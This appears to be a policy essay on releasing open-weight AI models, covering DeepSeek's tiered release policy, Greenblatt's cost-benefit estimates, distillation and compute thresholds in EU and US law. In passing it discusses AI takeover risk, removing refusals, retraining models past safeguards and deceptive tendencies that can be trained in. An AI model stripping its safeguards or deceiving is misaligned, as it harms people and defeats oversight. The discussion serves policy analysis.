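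Delaying a release helps only if defenders use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its hacking-capable model Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had a head start of about five months before a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, arrived. Z.ai also held back that model's weights, but for only two weeks, while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is about a tenth of the head start Anthropic gave.

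Anthropic could gain five months because it was well ahead of every open-weight developer. A developer in the middle of the field can't do the same alone. If every developer reasons that others will publish anyway, all of them publish, even if each would have preferred that none did. An agreement or law that covered the main developers would change that reasoning for all of them.

Some people also apply this argument to countries. In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American companies signed an open letter warning that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models could undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese AI (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority,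 and expects it to cede the field to China otherwise. Such a policy could improve the models that ordinary companies use, but it would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model available.

### Greenblatt's costs and benefits

Greenblatt's 2025 essay is about models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. He compares publishing such models with keeping them closed behind good safeguards, and is unusually explicit in trying to put numbers on both sides.

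He estimates that publication would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of these come from an added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. He puts that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000 a year, so his total requires either a chance of about 0.33% or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. He calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends heavily on the number of reasonably competent bioterrorists.

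At $1 million to $10 million per life, the annual damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights, such as economic growth, are that large. If those were the only benefits that mattered, he would consider these releases harmful.

He nevertheless thinks the benefits probably outweigh the costs, because open weights could help reduce a much larger risk. He gives a roughly 30% chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans, and expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies fine-tune models freely, study versions that don't refuse, and examine a model's internal workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

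With a world population of about 8.2 billion, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths. The releases would need to prevent only one in 16,000 of those deaths to offset a year's 100,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and the releases could instead increase the larger risk. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. An increase of the same size would add another 100,000 expected deaths.

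He does not campaign for such releases, and he says a company that made one on its own would be taking a "unilateral and aggressive" action. But he thinks people who worry mainly about loss of control should not campaign against them either. He would change his mind about models that could speed up algorithmic progress in AI by about half, copy themselves and survive without human help, or substantially accelerate research on new biological weapons. Giving safety researchers better access to closed models would also weaken his case for open ones.

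Greenblatt wrote the essay shortly after Claude Opus 4 appeared in May 2025. Hong and colleagues' later trial found no significant effect of that year's models on whether novices finished the central laboratory tasks, so those models may have helped amateurs less than he feared. But the trial was too small to be conclusive, and it does not bear on his argument about stronger models.

### The case for openness

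Open weights have practical benefits, whatever one believes about AI takeover. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer, which matters to a hospital or a law firm. AISI points out that the organisation can also depend on the model, because a provider can't change or withdraw it. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a network signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

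Competition brings prices down. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, each task cost $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so customers can leave a host that raises its prices. Without open weights, a few companies would decide who may use the strongest AI, for what, and on what terms.

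Defenders need capable models that will help them investigate attacks, and they can't wait for a provider to approve an exception during an incident. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face told reporters that it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests.

Open weights also let researchers study models without a company's permission. Yue and colleagues showed that some reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities, which they could do because they were able to sample the original models thousands of times. O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering and the research on removing refusals also depend on access to weights. AISI's Model Transparency team uses open-weight models for part of its work. The public would know much less about how safe the models are if developers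 were the only ones who could run such experiments.

These benefits are large, but like the risks, they should be measured against what is already available. Hugging Face already had GLM-5.2, and a hospital with a good private model gains only the improvement over that model when a better one appears. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 17% named inadequate model performance as a challenge with open models, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure. For many users, cheaper and simpler deployment may be worth more than the next release. People whose work is at the limit of what open-weight models can do, including many security and safety researchers, gain the most from a stronger one.

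### Three quantities that would settle much of it

The relevant lag is between ceilings in a dangerous field, measured on tests the developers haven't seen. If that lag is ten months, holding back a closed model gives defenders time to do a lot, but if it is two, they can do little more than fix the worst flaws. A developer of open-weight models also needs a forecast of when the next comparable release will come, since that limits what it can achieve by withholding its own model.

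Before publishing a model, its developer could measure the cost of uplift directly by training the best existing open-weight model until it matches the new one in the dangerous field, using only data and teacher models that outsiders can get. If this takes $30,000, about the price of the small coding runs of 2025, the release saves an attacker very little. If it takes $10 million and a team of specialists, the release gives a great deal to people who have neither. However, a failed attempt may only mean that the developer used a poor method.

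The balance between attack and defence is the hardest to measure, because the same ability serves both. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, who says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Researchers can measure the speed of repair. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. If software makers delivered fixes within hours, an attacker with the same model would have far less time to use such attacks.

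In biology, defences take longer to build, but some would work against every model. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. It would also reduce the risk from weights that people have already downloaded.

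## What do developers' policies and the law require before weights are released?

Most release rules apply to a model as its developer finished it, although others can make it much more capable afterwards. One might expect DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 to account for this, because the company wrote it with open weights in mind and still intends to publish them.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

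DeepSeek offers its models as downloadable weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence, and as a hosted service. ChinaTechNews reports that the new policy requires separate approval for each, so a model approved for the hosted service can't automatically be released as weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company's reason is that it has less control over a model once the weights are out.

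DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it repeats the tests with the server-side protections switched off.

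The company then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. This puts the model in one of three tiers, separately for each area, so a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still be in the top tier for hacking. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of the conditions:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights | Approval |
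|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | the usual safety assessment | standard procedure |
| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, and consideration of a staged release | ethics committee |
| L3 | at least equal to the closed frontier | red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin | ethics committee |

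DeepSeek's red lines mark levels of risk that the company won't accept. It takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) says the framework defines them by the setting where people use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that would make the harm possible.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Trying to remove hacking ability may have little effect, as Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro showed.

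DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. People who build and sell the models therefore help decide whether to publish them, although DeepSeek requires the teams that run safety tests to be independent of those that manage releases. The committee can invite outside experts, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) doesn't mention any outsider with a vote.

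Outsiders will be able to check only part of this. Each model card has to state which risks DeepSeek evaluated, summarise the results and give the reasons for release. But the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margins, so readers may not learn how wide those margins are.

The policy's status is also unclear. On 4 December, the day after publication, 观察者网 noticed that DeepSeek had removed the policy from its website. The 观察者网 article gives no reason for the removal and describes the policy from copies that other people had saved.

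### A model that improves after it passes

Suppose DeepSeek has a model that scores 50 on its hacking tests, while the strongest open-weight model scores 52 and the best closed model scores 75. DeepSeek's model is in L1, so the company can publish the weights after its usual assessment. A month later, another company gives the model a cheap round of reinforcement learning, and its score rises to 60. If it had scored 60 before release, it would have been in L2, and DeepSeek would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

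A jump of this size is realistic, since Surge AI's run on Kimi K2.7 Code produced a larger one on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

As reported, DeepSeek's policy doesn't cover further training of a released model by outsiders. Tests without guardrails leave the model's trained refusals in place and don't show what more training would add. DeepSeek also reassesses its models at major version updates, so it would have to assess the model again if it did the extra training itself and published the result as a new version, but no new assessment is required when an outsider does the same training. According to 程, DeepSeek does follow public reports and research on its released models. It might therefore hear about the improvement, but it couldn't recall the weights.

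For stronger models, the policy leaves room to consider gains from later training. The red lines depend partly on the source of the threat, so evaluators could consider an attacker with the money and skill to retrain the model. DeepSeek also says that for L2 models it will prefer safeguards that keep working after release. L1 models get neither the red-line analysis nor these stricter safeguards. Their evaluators must record how uncertain the risk estimate is and could mention further training there, but the reports don't suggest that this would change a model's tier.

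The omission matters less if the same training would improve the older model just as much, but DeepSeek's comparison of the two models as released can't show whether it would.

DeepSeek could fix this by giving the candidate and the strongest open-weight model the same short training run before assigning a tier. It could also avoid the extra training and treat any candidate within a few points of the reference as L2. The policy has no fixed numerical limits, so evaluators could probably do either without a formal change, but they would also be free to do neither.

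The reference also changes as stronger open-weight models are published. Once the outside company publishes its improved version, the strongest open-weight model scores 60, so a new candidate that scores 59 is in L1, the lowest tier. L1 therefore allows risk to accumulate through a series of small steps.

Asking what a model is inclined to do is also less useful for open weights. According to 刘, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that also tends to. That distinction makes sense for a hosted model, whose behaviour the company controls, but anyone with the weights can train the tendency into the model.

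### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's written rules are more explicit about gains in ability after release. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework calls for evaluators to approximate what a determined attacker could get a model to do. It gives fine-tuning as an example of how to do this when OpenAI plans to release the weights. The malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss followed from this approach.

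Under the same framework, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" level. For a hosted model, these can include filters and account bans. An open-weight model would need safeguards that survive retraining, and no published method does so against a determined attacker, so a model rated High would be very hard to release with open weights. But OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so its limits, like DeepSeek's tiers, can rise after a rival's release.

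Google's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. Many of these precautions protect the weights from theft, which would be pointless if Google published them, so a model that reached such a level would presumably stay closed. Google tests for early signs that a model is approaching a level, which leaves some room for progress before the next test. If Google then finds dangerous capabilities in an open-weight Gemma model it has already released, it can't recall the weights and can only withhold the next version.

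Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 linked release more directly to risk. Meta would keep a model internal if it significantly helped someone towards a catastrophic outcome, and would stop development if the model could uniquely enable one. Because of the word "uniquely", the strictest category depends on what people could already do without the model, a baseline that changes over time, as it does in DeepSeek's policy.

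Alibaba and Tencent, two other Chinese developers, recently said they would take the more limited step of reducing their advanced models' hacking abilities to make the weights safer to release, 观察者网 reports. This helps only until someone trains the abilities back in.

Companies can change all these policies whenever they like. Laws are harder to change, but the main AI laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, and compute is a poor measure of the abilities a model can gain from distillation.

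### Why distillation strains compute thresholds

Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a regulator can check it against chips and electricity bills, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Compute has also been a rough guide to ability for models trained from scratch.

Distillation weakens that link, because the student benefits from training that somebody else did. Suppose one company trains a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Another company distils the teacher's programming skills into a base model that was trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, using 10²³ more. The student's total is 5.1 × 10²⁴, about a sixtieth of the teacher's, even if it programs nearly as well.

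Thinking Machines also used a model improved by reinforcement learning to teach a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. Counting only the compute used to train the copy would leave out nearly all of the compute that produced the gains.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would instead overstate what some students can do. If a school trained a tiny model on a few hundred of the teacher's answers, the model would be counted as having used more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations, although it could do very little. A fair share of the teacher's compute would have to reflect how much ability the student gained. Measuring that requires testing the student, and a regulator with good test results would have less need for the compute figure.

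Compute thresholds are becoming less reliable even without distillation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. A threshold of 10²⁶ could therefore miss some of the most capable models, and an open-weight developer that learns from those models may need even less compute.

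### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute on other grounds, including its abilities.

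Under the Act's recitals, a model's training compute includes the compute used before deployment for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If a developer has a teacher model write training examples, the compute used to write them counts toward the total. The recitals do not list the compute used to train the teacher, which is far larger.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and their developers must meet the safety duties even if they publish the weights.

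The licence matters too. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify as open, but Kimi K3's, with its conditions for larger companies, probably does not.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model also becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the modifier can't determine or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant compute threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

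This rule works for heavy retraining. Cursor says it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as went into the Kimi base model, which is about nine times the limit. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would be responsible for it as a provider.

Training can improve a model while using far less compute than the limit, which is a third of the original training compute. A common approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Thinking Machines brought the model to 70% on AIME 2024 with imitation and on-policy distillation, which together took 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about one three-thousandth of the original compute, or one thousandth of the limit.

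The limit is generous because thousands of hospitals, banks and small firms fine-tune models, and few of them could carry out a provider's duties for what may be a harmless change. But if people who make modifications below the limit have no such duties, only the original developer can foresee what those modifications could do. When the original model was trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, as Qwen3-8B-Base was, the Act doesn't presume that its developer has to assess systemic risk either.

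### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, so a company can't stay below the threshold by labeling part of its training a later update.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train such a model. A small team that distils new skills into a downloaded model uses a tiny fraction of it. The law therefore counts later gains when the original developer uses enough compute to produce them, but not when outsiders produce them with little compute.

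Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed version. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These duties apply to published weights as well as hosted models. But SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and doesn't set a level of ability above which a developer must keep its weights private. A large developer could follow the law and still leave further training by outsiders out of its risk assessment, unless it had promised in its framework to include it.

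If Anthropic counts compute the way SB 53 does, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below the law's compute threshold for a frontier model, though many may exceed the EU's lower threshold.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation directly. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Some student models would therefore have been covered because of their teachers, even if their own training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

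The clause had gaps, however. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $5 million buys two million hours, over 1,000 times what Alibaba used for its on-policy distillation experiment with Qwen3. The text also defined distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model trains a smaller one. On-policy distillation updates the student much as reinforcement learning does, so lawyers could have disputed whether the clause covered it. Transferring a small model's improvement to a larger one would clearly have fallen outside the definition.

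Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended text closely follows California's, including its definition of a frontier model, and drops the separate clause on distillation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will count the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it won't cover a student model merely because it covers the teacher model.

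### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Each of its three main proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This kind of rule suits open weights best because the government would act while the developer still had the only copy of the weights. For the rule to work, the regulator would have to consider what others could build from the model.

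Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but it too would let the government block a dangerous model. A regulator could block a hosted model whenever evidence of danger appeared, but for an open-weight model it would need that evidence before release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could train a model further before its release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Whether that liability should cover an open-weight model that someone else has retrained is a hard question, because the original developer may have had no part in the training that led to the harm. Liability would give developers a strong reason to measure how much later training could raise a model's abilities, and an exemption would remove that reason, but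 liability could also discourage them from publishing harmless models.

### The dispute of July 2026

Debate over federal rules intensified sharply after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. Some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

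Supporters of measures such as bans and sanctions were mainly concerned about national security and unfair copying. A ban would deprive the accused developers of American business customers, and sanctions could punish them in cases where a breach of contract claim could not.

Technology companies answered with the open letter against premature restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed it, and Google and OpenAI joined later. The signatories argued that open weights give more people access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also argued that openness makes it easier to develop safeguards and helps defenders more than attackers. To address distillation, they preferred targeted legal and commercial remedies to broad limits on open models. Many of these companies have a financial interest in the outcome; Nvidia, for example, sells chips used to run models.

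Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, and others accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business of selling access to closed models. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his aim.

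Amodei's main argument was that a ban would not stop the people he worries about. It would bind legitimate American businesses, but criminals and terrorists would probably keep using the models. An authoritarian government could also train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, and rules about published weights would not affect that. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

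He also disputed the letter's claims about safety. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years. He thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to benefit from broad access, and wants tests, rather than assumptions, to settle such questions. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its breach suggests that the letter's supporters have a better case in cybersecurity.

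A law that applied the same test to open and closed models would not measure the same risk in both, because the test would miss what an open-weight model could do after others trained it further. Amodei wants direct tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, but does not say whether they should include further training. If they don't, an open-weight model could pass and later become more dangerous than a closed model that failed.

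Under this rule, developers of open-weight models would face a more expensive test and a stricter result, which the letter's signatories might fear when a closed competitor backs the rule. Making the tests free for developers and having an independent body run them could reduce that burden. Amodei also mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training, which might make open weights safer and so easier to approve.

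An American law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights on a Chinese website. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work, and that China's government would have to agree to them. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. DeepSeek's policy includes chemical and biological tests of models without guardrails, so developers in the two countries may partly agree on what to test. They would still have to agree on how much further training the tests should include and who, other than the developer, should see the results.
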